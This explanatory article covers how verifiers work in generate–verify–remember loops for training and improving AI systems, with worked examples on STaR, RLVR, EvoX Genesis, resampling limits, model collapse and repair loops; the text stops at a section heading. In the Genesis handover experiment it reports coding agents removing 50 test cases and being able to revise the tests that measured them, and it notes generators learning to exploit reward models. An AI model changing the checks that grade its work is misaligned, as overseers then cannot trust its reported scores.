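# The role of verifiers in generate–verify loops for self-improving AI systems

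## What a generate–verify–remember loop is

A generate–verify–remember loop improves an AI system using its own attempts. A model proposes answers to a problem, a check filters them, and the ones that pass change the starting point for the next attempts. Developers use these loops to train language models in mathematics and programming, to have software agents build large programs over several days, and to run machine-learning experiments unattended. The loops are attractive because checking an answer is often much faster than producing one. Running a program against its tests takes seconds, while finding someone to write a correct program and explain the reasoning takes much longer.

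The loop has three components. The *generator* is the model or program that proposes candidates, which may be answers, proofs, programs or changes to an existing program. The *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores candidates, and can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. The *record* is what the loop carries from one round of generating, verifying and updating to the next. It can be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or material outside the model, such as stored solutions, notes or program code.

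```
record ← starting weights, files or notes
for each round:
    task ← next task
    candidates ← k proposals from generator(task, record)
    for each candidate in candidates:
        verdict ← verifier(task, candidate)
        if verdict is "accept":
            record ← update(record, candidate)
```

The generator reads the record in the fourth line, and the last line writes to it. Without either step, every round would start from the same place. The "if" line is a *gate*, a rule that lets a candidate change the record only if it passes a check. Many working systems collect a whole round of accepted candidates before they update anything. Some replace the gate with a score, so that a candidate the gate would have rejected also changes the record by making similar candidates less likely.

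### From generate-and-test to self-play

Generating and testing are the older parts of the loop. By the 1970s, AI researchers were describing a problem as a test that recognises solutions and a generator of possible ones. A test for solutions does not provide a way to generate them. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, but nobody could write a program that produced winning chess moves outright, so chess programs generated alternatives and evaluated them. Plain generate-and-test stops when a candidate passes, and the generator is not improved for the next problem.

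Self-play programs added the "remember" step. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules and began with random play. A neural network and a search through possible continuations chose the moves for both sides. The rules determined the score at the end of each game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to predict that score more accurately and to match the search's move choices more closely, and later games used the adjusted network. With 5,000 specialised processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

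AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also tested each newly trained network against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new network won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped that test and updated a single network continually. So at least in board games, a loop can work without a contest between the old and new versions, provided that the result of each game still drives the training.

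### Good candidates and accepted candidates

*Ground truth* is whether a candidate is in fact good, which can differ from the verifier's verdict. The rules of chess define what winning is, so a verdict based on them cannot be wrong, but most verifiers lack that guarantee. For example, if an answer key holds "0.5" and a model answers "1/2", a checker that compares the text may reject the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this example in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. They add that ground truth depends on what the designer wants. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a bad candidate, and accepting it is an error.

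Two rates describe how well a verifier's verdicts match the ground truth. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, of which 40 work. A test suite that accepts 36 of the working programs and 6 of the 60 broken ones has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Both rates are needed because a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100%. In figures that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a TPR of 89.6% and an FPR of zero, while a language model acting as verifier had a TPR of 83.8% and an FPR of 33.6%. The two rates and the share of good candidates among the proposals together determine what share of the accepted candidates is good.

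No verifier can accept a good candidate that the generator never produced. *Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled candidates is good. If each sample independently has probability p of being good, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A generator that succeeds one time in ten has a coverage of 10% with one sample, about 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty. If p is zero, coverage is zero for any number of samples.

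### A record in the weights: STaR

The same feedback can affect one task or many, depending on how it is used. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coding agent repairing a fault. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error message and revises the patch, so the feedback affects only that repair. If developers later fine-tune the model (train it further) on the successful and failed attempts, the feedback changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour on every later task. Stored memory is an intermediate option that outlasts the episode but leaves the model unchanged. An engineer can read an external record, undo one entry or transfer all of it to a different model, none of which is easy with weights. But changed weights also affect problems for which nobody has stored anything.

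STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is an early and clear example of a loop that changes the model's weights. It started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and datasets of questions and correct answers without worked reasoning. One of these was CommonsenseQA, with 9,741 training questions and five options for each. Each round had four steps.

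1. The model read ten worked examples and a question, then wrote out its reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A comparison with the answer key served as the verifier. If the answer matched, the reasoning went into a training set.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the researchers supplied the correct answer as a hint and asked for the reasoning again. Attempts that now reached the right answer joined the training set, with the hint removed.
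4. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on this training set, and the resulting model began the next round.

The fourth step started from the original model every time to avoid overfitting, so one round could help the next only through the reasoning that the improved model wrote. The hints in the third step helped the training set cover more questions. A question that the model always fails adds nothing to that set, so without hints the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

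On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the evaluation questions correctly when prompted with worked examples, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the bare answers. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which may slightly overstate STaR's accuracy but is unlikely to explain its whole lead over fine-tuning on the same answers. STaR did less well on grade-school word problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7% and more than two thirds of the training problems never yielded an accepted solution.

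The answer key could not test the reasoning behind an answer. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five, and the researchers found accepted reasoning that merely asserted its conclusion. When they sampled more varied attempts to raise coverage, more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them were weaker. The loop also needed a generator with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve through the loop even on arithmetic.

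The most common form of the loop in training today is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models. The model samples a group of responses to each problem, and an automatic check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the approach popular, the checks tested whether final answers were correct and ran programs against test cases. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If none is correct, all eight score zero and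 the group yields no effective learning signal, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes. RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, according to Gupta and Joshi, and developers have shifted some of their effort from improving the algorithm to supplying checkable problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using a standard algorithm and attributes essentially all of the model's gains at this stage of training to larger, more varied and more verifiable data and environments.

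### A record outside the model: EvoX Genesis

A large software project takes longer than any single session of a coding agent. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoX Genesis, a system in which temporary agents work on a persistent project. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, and the system keeps its record in a version-controlled repository, which holds the accepted code, its tests, and notes for each directory on what the code there has to do.

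An agent starts from the current accepted version of the code and one directory. It works in a separate copy, may delegate parts of the job to child agents, and returns a proposed change with a report. The agent that assigned the work then reviews the change against compiler messages, tests of existing behaviour, the limits of the assignment and checks that the parts fit together. Programs therefore supply much of the evidence for verification, but a model makes the decision. If the reviewing agent accepts the change, every later agent inherits it; otherwise the accepted version stays the same. The working agent's conversation ends either way, but an agent can preserve a lesson from a failed attempt by committing it as a note or a test.

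In the main experiment, the agents used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and had to write a C compiler, starting from a repository with two configuration files and no compiler code. The run took 123.4 hours and 1,019 archived agent episodes, and cost US$44.38 in model charges. The finished compiler passed all 220 cases of one standard C test suite and 32 of 36 LLVM test programs. It also passed 93 of 100 randomly generated programs, and the other seven timed out under Clang, an established compiler, as well.

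The 100 random programs best show how the record worked in practice, because the agents ran the same set at three points. At first, 61 passed. After a series of repairs, 93 passed, including all of the original 61, and all 93 still passed after a later revision of the compiler. Accepted repairs therefore survived further work, at least on these programs. The cause of these results is harder to identify, because Huang and colleagues report one run for each experiment and have only planned the studies that would vary the organisation of the agents or the inherited notes. People also wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites and started the second phase of the run.

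A separate experiment tested whether a different model could use the record. Agents running on GLM 5.2 had built another C compiler, and fresh agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash took over the repository without access to the earlier conversations. The score on one group of LLVM tests rose from 1,558 of 1,870 to 1,820 of 1,820, but much of that rise did not come from improvements to the compiler. An audit found that the test runner had wrongly failed 190 working programs, so the true starting score was 1,748. The agents also removed 50 cases from the set for documented reasons, such as unsupported features. The handover worked, but the two scores do not measure the same thing because the agents could revise the tests.

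Other external records are simpler or larger than a project's history. *Rehearse* (2026) sets out to improve the basic loop for automated machine-learning research. In that loop, an agent edits the training code, trains a model from start to finish and keeps the edit only if the score goes up, so the record only needs to contain the best code so far. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keep an archive of many programs.

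### What counts as self-improvement

A loop improves itself when earlier rounds give later ones a better starting point. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the process run without continuing human annotation or correction, and that each round build on the results of those before it. It allows separate verifiers and teacher models as long as the loop runs automatically once someone has started it. STaR, which relied on an answer key, and Genesis, which relied on outside test suites, can therefore still count as self-improving.

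Retrying until something passes does not by itself make a system self-improving. With fifty tries and a perfect verifier, a generator that succeeds one time in ten will solve the problem more than 99% of the time, but it will need just as many tries tomorrow. A fair test compares the starting record with a later one on the same new tasks, with the same number of attempts. In STaR's arithmetic runs without hints, the model generally added numbers of a given length badly until it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter, so its later successes depended on the earlier ones.

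How widely an improvement applies depends on the record the loop keeps. STaR stores its improvements in the model's weights, and these raised accuracy on questions outside the training set. The gains in the Genesis run are limited to one compiler, and the experiment did not test whether the same agents would write a second one faster. *Recursive* self-improvement is a stronger claim, that a system's gains increase its capacity to produce further gains. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds evidence of this only in limited settings and cautions that repeated optimization does not establish it. STaR partly fits this definition because each improved model writes the next training set, but the procedure for training a new model on that set stays the same in every round.

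## How filtering turns repeated guesses into improvement

A verifier improves the pool of candidates by removing a larger share of the bad ones than of the good ones, though it leaves each remaining candidate unchanged. If the improved pool is recorded and used in the next round, the generator starts that round from a higher level than before.

### The odds rule

Let p be the share of good candidates among everything the generator proposes for a task. Good candidates that pass the verifier make up p·TPR of all proposals, and bad ones that pass make up (1 − p)·FPR. The share of good candidates among the accepted ones is

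p′ = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Statisticians call p′ the verifier's *precision*. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of good candidates for each bad one:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p)) × (TPR / FPR).

Filtering multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by TPR/FPR. Suppose a generator is right one time in ten, and a verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good and 900 are bad. The verifier accepts 90 of the good ones and 45 of the bad ones, so 90 of the 135 accepted candidates, or 66.7%, are good. Filtering has raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, a factor of 18.

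In this example, the FPR matters much more than the TPR. Cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% would raise the share of accepted candidates that are good to 90.9%, while raising the TPR from 90% to 100% would raise it only to 69.0%. Wrongly rejecting good candidates mainly means that more attempts are needed. If the FPR is zero, every accepted candidate is good, even when the TPR is low. A verifier whose TPR equals its FPR doesn't change the share of good candidates, however strict it is, and one whose TPR is below its FPR lowers that share.

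### Repeating the filter

Suppose that training on the accepted candidates makes the generator reproduce their mix exactly. The second round then starts with 66.7% good candidates, and the verifier again multiplies the odds of a good candidate by 18, to 36 to 1, or 97.3%. A third round raises them to 648 to 1, or 99.8%. Without a record of accepted candidates, every round starts at 10% and ends at 66.7%. If the generator never produces a good candidate (p = 0), the odds stay at zero however many rounds are run.

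These figures depend on four assumptions: the generator learns the accepted mix perfectly, the TPR and FPR stay the same as the generator improves, the verifier errs independently in each round, and p is the same for every task. None holds exactly in practice.

The independence of errors matters most. If a test suite always gives the same program the same verdict, the 45 bad programs that passed once would pass again. If the generator learned to write only programs like the 135 accepted ones, all of them would pass, so the TPR and FPR would both be 100% and the share of good programs would stay at 66.7%. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is good, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. Errors of real verifiers are at least partly systematic. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that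 a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding votes from such judges can even lower precision, if it raises the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones. Iyengar found this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a similar endpoint. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a version that penalises the model for moving away from the original generator, and proves that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible model approaches the original generator's distribution restricted to accepted answers. In the worked example, 66.7% of the answers in that distribution are good. With no penalty, any mix of accepted answers earns the full reward, even if all of them are wrong.

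The verifier's rates can also change. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that the FPR rose with the generator's ability, so the same tests accepted a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. If this happened within a loop, the multiplier of 18 would shrink each round unless the TPR also rose.

An average p can hide tasks that the generator never solves. Suppose it succeeds 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so the average is still 10%. Filtering raises the share of good candidates to 81.8% on the solvable tasks and leaves it at zero on the others, for an average of 40.9%. In later rounds the average approaches 50%, unless what the model learns on the solvable tasks helps it with the rest. Real generators show this pattern. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average.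 If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. Iyengar calculated 61% from the success rates on individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the gain from filtering a general definition that also covers verifiers with scores. Let f be a generator, g a verifier, and Q(f) the average true quality of the generator's outputs over a set of prompts. The verifier scores each output y to a prompt x, and a weight function w converts the score into a weight. Reweighting the generator's outputs gives a new distribution, f_g:

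f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(score_g(x, y)).

A weight of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones is ordinary filtering. The *generation–verification gap* is the difference in quality that the reweighting makes:

gap(f, g) = Q(f_g) − Q(f).

For a single task with an accept-or-reject verifier, the gap is p′ − p, which is 56.7 percentage points in the worked example. If A is the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts, some algebra turns the odds rule into

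p′ − p = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / A.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when a generator's outputs are all good or all bad, because filtering then has nothing to separate. The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, is zero when the verifier accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate. With several tasks, the definition reweights the outputs to each prompt separately before averaging, so the gap is only 30.9 points in the example where half of the tasks are unsolvable.

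The gap describes a filtered set of outputs, and the loop still has to get that improvement into the model. If the quality of the updated model differs from that of the filtered distribution by at most ε, then

Q(f_next) − Q(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε.

The bound follows from subtracting Q(f) from the updated model's quality, which is at least Q(f_g) − ε. If training loses at most 10 of the 56.7 points, the model still improves by at least 46.7 points.

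Song and colleagues derive three conditions for improvement from this framework.

- *Varied outputs.* A generator that always picks the most likely next word produces one answer per prompt, which leaves the verifier nothing to choose between.
- *Informative verification.* The gap is certain to be positive if, for every prompt, better outputs tend to get higher weights.
- *A faithful update.* The new model has to reproduce the filtered distribution closely enough that ε is smaller than the gap.

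Calculating the gap requires ground truth, so the verifier alone cannot show whether the bound guarantees any improvement. Comparing the model before and after training can mislead, because fine-tuning may teach the model the answer format that a benchmark expects, raising its score by more than the gap without improving its answers. Song and colleagues therefore measure the gap directly. They also divide it by the remaining room for improvement, since a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point. Measured gaps vary widely between models and types of check, and some are zero or negative.

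### Why resampling has an accuracy ceiling

Many systems skip the record and draw candidates until one passes. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a random candidate, so s = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a good answer with up to N attempts is

p′ × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the verifier's precision, which does not depend on N. For the generator and verifier in the worked example, the formula gives these values:

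| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of submitting a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 66.6% |

After 50 attempts, the generator has almost certainly produced a good answer, but the system still submits a bad one a third of the time. Other selection methods can also fall short of coverage. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on MATH, while its majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%.

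Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer programs. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of hidden tests for the same tasks as the ground truth. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to integers but passed because the original tests contained only integers.

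Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. The odds rule predicts this even if the tests have the same TPR and FPR for every model, because a lower p leads to a lower p′. Some of the weaker models could therefore never match the accuracy of a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. This happens whenever the weaker model's passing programs are correct less often than the stronger model's single attempts.

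Further attempts can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program 1 and each unsolved task 0, and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each wrong program that passed. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computation. At high enough penalties, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The size of the effect varied between models, and for some, many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

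If a verifier gives scores, a stricter threshold may raise the ceiling. Each threshold has its own TPR and FPR, and plotting the TPR against the FPR for all thresholds produces the *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy on a given task depends only on p and this curve. As the threshold rises, fewer candidates pass and the search takes longer. If the TPR and FPR reach zero together, their ratio approaches the slope m of the curve at its starting point, and accuracy approaches

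m·p / (m·p + 1 − p).

When p is 10%, a slope of 18 gives the same 66.7% accuracy as before, and a slope of 100 gives 91.7%. Accuracy reaches 100% if some threshold accepts good candidates and no bad ones. A common alternative to a threshold is to take the highest-scoring of N candidates, which leads to the same limit as N grows.

Results from a few attempts per task reveal little about this limit, because they depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the threshold is lenient. Dorner and colleagues prove that early results are usually compatible with both no further gain and eventual perfection. On one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they found that different verifiers gave almost identical accuracy when choosing among up to three samples, but diverged with more. On the full test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally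 well with little computation, but clearly differed with more. Developers should therefore compare verifiers at the strictness the loop will use.

### Model collapse and convergence to the verifier

A model fitted to limited data makes errors, and a new model trained on its outputs inherits them. The new model also adds errors of its own, because it too learns from a finite sample. Repeated over many rounds, training on model outputs can seriously degrade the model, which researchers call *model collapse*.

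*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a verifier filters the outputs in each round. It uses linear regression, where the model is a list of coefficients, θ, and the true coefficients are θ*. The current model generates data points, and the verifier accepts those that lie close enough to the predictions of its own coefficients, θ_c, which the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". A new model then learns from the accepted points alone.

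One round of filtering can improve the model. Coefficients estimated from little data contain random error, and discarding points that disagree with the verifier reduces it. Filtering also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, θ_c, which may differ from the true coefficients, θ*. The model improves if this pull adds less error than filtering removes, which requires a reasonably accurate verifier and enough accepted points.

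Over many rounds, the pull towards the verifier wins. If θ_k stands for the model's coefficients after k rounds, there is a constant ρ between 0 and 1 such that

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise.

The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted points grows without limit from round to round. The true coefficients, θ*, do not appear in the bound. The model converges to the verifier's coefficients whether or not they are close to θ*, and a stricter verifier only speeds up the convergence.

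A made-up example with a single coefficient shows how an early gain can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, the model starts at 7, and each round halves its distance from the verifier's value. Ignoring noise, the model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, and eventually to 11. Its error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds and then rises to 1. Stopping after two rounds would have been best, but no one could have known this from the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier's value were 14, the final error would be 4, larger than the initial 3, which Yi and colleagues define as collapse. If the verifier's value were exactly 10, the model would keep getting closer to the true value.

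The experiments provide stronger evidence for the early gains than for the later reversal. In one, an image generator started from 500 handwritten digits, and a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its outputs for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality levelled off early or got worse. The successful verifier had been trained on 60,000, so the loop passed on information that the verifier already contained.

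In another experiment, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles, and the filter kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, scores rose and then levelled off, while without filtering they stayed near the starting score. Because the filter judged summaries against human-written ones, the experiment could not show the long-run effect of a biased verifier. The theory also assumes a single true set of coefficients, and language may have no equivalent.

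*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier with no bias. It also uses linear regression, but its verifier accepts a generated answer only if it lies within a tolerance δ of the true value. The smallest δ does not always work best, and neither does the least random generator.

Noise in the generator's answers helps because it sometimes cancels the model's errors. If there is little noise, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already handled well, and training on them leaves the original error almost unchanged. With more noise, the verifier also accepts some answers that the noise has brought within its tolerance δ, and training on those corrects the model. With full fine-tuning, a noise level σ well above δ and enough accepted samples, the part of the squared error inherited from the original model is multiplied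 by roughly (δ/σ)⁴, so halving the tolerance reduces it about sixteenfold. Too much noise makes the result worse again, because the new model fits the noise.

When training updates only some of the model's parameters, as many fine-tuning methods do to save compute, tightening the tolerance can reduce the total error at first and then increase it. The frozen parameters keep their errors, which affect every generated answer, and a tighter tolerance leaves fewer accepted samples to average these errors out.

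Sheen and Zhou find that when training updates all the parameters over repeated rounds, the initial error shrinks geometrically if the tolerance is small enough relative to the noise, but cannot shrink quickly if the tolerance is large. Even a verifier with access to the truth therefore needs a generator with varied outputs, which is also one of Song and colleagues' conditions.

### The Variance Inequality

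The odds rule assumes unlimited samples and perfect learning in every round. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) instead models a single small, noisy training step. The generator samples outputs, the verifier gives each output a weight based on a score, and an *updater* adjusts the model's parameters to make highly weighted outputs more likely.

Let F be the model's true performance and g* its gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises F fastest. The loop has no access to g*, only to the verifier's scores, and its actual update is

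ĝ = ρg* + ξ_G + ξ_V + b.

Here ρ is the alignment between the verifier's scores and true performance (unrelated to the constant in Yi and colleagues' bound). The terms ξ_G and ξ_V are random noise from the generator and the verifier, with variances σ_G² and σ_V², and b is a systematic bias. Let η be the step size and L an upper limit on how sharply F curves. If b is negligible, the noise terms are uncorrelated with g* and with each other, and the step is small, then performance rises on average whenever

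ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2) · (ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²).

This is the *Variance Inequality*. The left side is the gain from moving in the right direction. The right side is the largest loss that curvature can cause. It grows with noise, which makes the step longer without making it more useful.

For example, let ‖g*‖² = 1, ρ = 0.8, ηL = 0.1 and σ_G² = 5. If σ_V² is also 5, the right side is about 0.53 and the inequality holds. With a noisier verifier (σ_V² = 20), the right side is about 1.28 and the inequality fails. Halving the step size lowers the right side to 0.64, so the inequality holds again. If ρ is positive and there is no bias, a small enough step always satisfies the inequality, so noise mainly limits how fast the model can safely learn.

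Chojecki concludes that developers whose training has stalled should strengthen the verifier rather than the generator. The inequality alone does not support that advice, since generator noise and verifier noise enter it in the same way. Chojecki also gives the practical reason for favoring the verifier, which is that generators vary by nature, while an external check or several judges can often make verification more precise.

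The Variance Inequality is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. A model may still improve when the inequality fails, because L is a worst-case limit on curvature and performance may curve less sharply along the actual step. This weakens one of Chojecki's main conclusions, that a model judging its own answers without outside help will typically stall because its judgments are as noisy as its answers. The inequality may well fail for such a model, but that does not prove the model will stall.

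Chojecki proves that, for a standard type of update, improvement requires a verifier that does not give every output the same score. If all the scores are the same, the expected update is zero, just as the odds do not change when TPR and FPR are equal. A broader theorem describes any smooth rule for changing the parameters as if a verifier had scored the model's outputs. But the proof derives the scores from the update, so the theorem applies even to a system with no separate check and cannot show that a loop needs one.

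The inequality also covers only a single step, and it neglects the verifier's bias b, which in Yi and colleagues' analysis determines where the model ends up in the long run. A loop could satisfy the inequality at first and still converge to the verifier's mistakes.

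## Where to put the check

A developer can place a check at five points: on each intermediate step, on the finished candidate, in training as a reward, at a gate before the record changes, or outside the loop as an audit. These positions differ in how early they catch an error and in how much information about the check reaches the generator. Detailed information speeds up the search but also helps the generator fit the check instead of the task, which is why an audit returns no information to the loop.

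### On each intermediate step

Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the generator gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a whole solution is right is 0.3^20, or about 3.5 in 100 billion. With a check only at the end, the generator would need about 29 billion complete attempts on average. With a perfect check on each step, it can repeat each step until it gets it right. Each step then takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 67 step attempts.

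*The Critical Horizon* (2026) considers a middle course, in which labels arrive only every k steps. If the generator in the example writes k steps before each check and starts that block again after an error, it writes 20/0.3^k steps on average:

| Steps between checks | Average number of steps written |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 |
| 2 | 222 |
| 5 | 8,230 |
| 10 | 3.4 million |
| 20 | 574 billion |

Checking every second step here even increases the number of checks, from 67 to 111, because most pairs of steps contain an error. Checking less often helps when steps are reliable. If each step is right 95% of the time, checking every fifth step instead of every step cuts the number of checks from 21 to about 5, while the number of steps written rises only from 21 to 26.

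*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a small language model proposed one move. MAKER had no perfect check, so it sampled answers for each move until one led every other by three votes. It also threw away overlong and badly formatted answers, which were more often wrong.

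If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the answer that leads by k votes is right with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). A model that is right 99% of the time would complete the puzzle in about 34% of runs with a required lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four, if its errors are independent. But voting would fail in the 20-step example if the other 70% of answers agreed on the same mistake, because voting selects the most common answer. A perfect check would still find the right answer as long as it appeared at least once.

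Many tasks do not divide this way. MAKER's prompts contained the strategy for the puzzle, so every position had one right move. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out such a plan from having the insight to find it. In a mathematical proof, checking each line for validity would produce 20 valid lines after 67 tries, but those lines might not prove the theorem. Similarly, in software design, a data structure may look fine until the rest of the program needs it. For agents that use tools, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear and must be estimated from the eventual outcome.

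Even when steps have right answers, labelling them may take human experts or formal verification. Developers can train a model, known as a *process reward model*, to judge steps, but this requires labelled steps, and a generator can learn to exploit the model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead derives a programmatic check from each operation's declared input and output types. This check needs no labels, but it can pass an incorrect step if the types match.

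*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes alone is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations that matter. The data would not cover them in the 20-step example, because almost no attempt succeeds. Step checks are most valuable in that case, when correct whole solutions are very rare but a program can recognise a correct step with little computation.

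### On the finished candidate

Checking the finished candidate works for any task whose result can be recognised as correct, and it leaves the generator free to choose how to reach that result. It also catches faults between steps, such as two correct functions that expect different units. But one early error wastes the whole attempt, and a pass or fail verdict alone doesn't show where the error was. Many coding systems therefore return the error message with the verdict and ask the model to repair the code.

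In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested such a loop with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters running on a laptop. One model wrote a program, and an executor ran it against the benchmark's tests. If the program failed, a model received the problem, the program and the error report, and revised the program up to three times. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed.

Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, solved 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval problems in a single attempt and 94.0 with the loop, averaged over five runs. On 427 MBPP problems, its score rose from 255.8 to 286.2. A smaller model could write the first draft with little effect on the result. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote it and Llama revised it, the HumanEval score was 93.6. An evolutionary search over more elaborate arrangements mostly led back to the simple loop, and its best result, 98.2, was not clearly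 better given the variation between runs. The choice of model mattered far more. A 3-billion-parameter model specialised in code solved 133.6 problems without a loop and 139.6 with one.

The loop mainly repaired programs that crashed. On HumanEval, depending on the arrangement of models, it fixed 50–67% of name errors, in which a program uses a name it never defined, but only 4–24% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives a wrong answer. An error report for an undefined name identifies the name and the line. For a wrong answer, it may show only that the result should have been 5 and was 3, which leaves the model to find the cause. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found the same pattern in larger models, which repaired about 77% of name errors and 45% of assertion errors on HumanEval. Wen describes one remedy, a small diagnostic model that predicts which lines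 are faulty before the generator revises them.

Further revision did harm when McAndrews removed early stopping and had the models revise every program, even those that had passed. In one run with Llama, the three rounds of revision lowered the number of solved problems by 7, 9 and 13. Llama broke 33 of the 76 programs that had been correct at the start, and the code-specialised model broke 19 of 132. With early stopping, Llama's total rose from 76 to 90, 92 and 93.

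The harm from revision grows with the share of programs that are already correct. If a model repairs 20% of wrong programs and breaks 20% of correct ones, revising everything lowers the number of correct programs once more than half are correct. Early stopping prevents this only if the verifier accepts correct programs, because any it wrongly rejects go back for revision. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues and stopped once a fix passed. Later rounds in that setup were wasteful rather than harmful.

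### Repair compared with resampling

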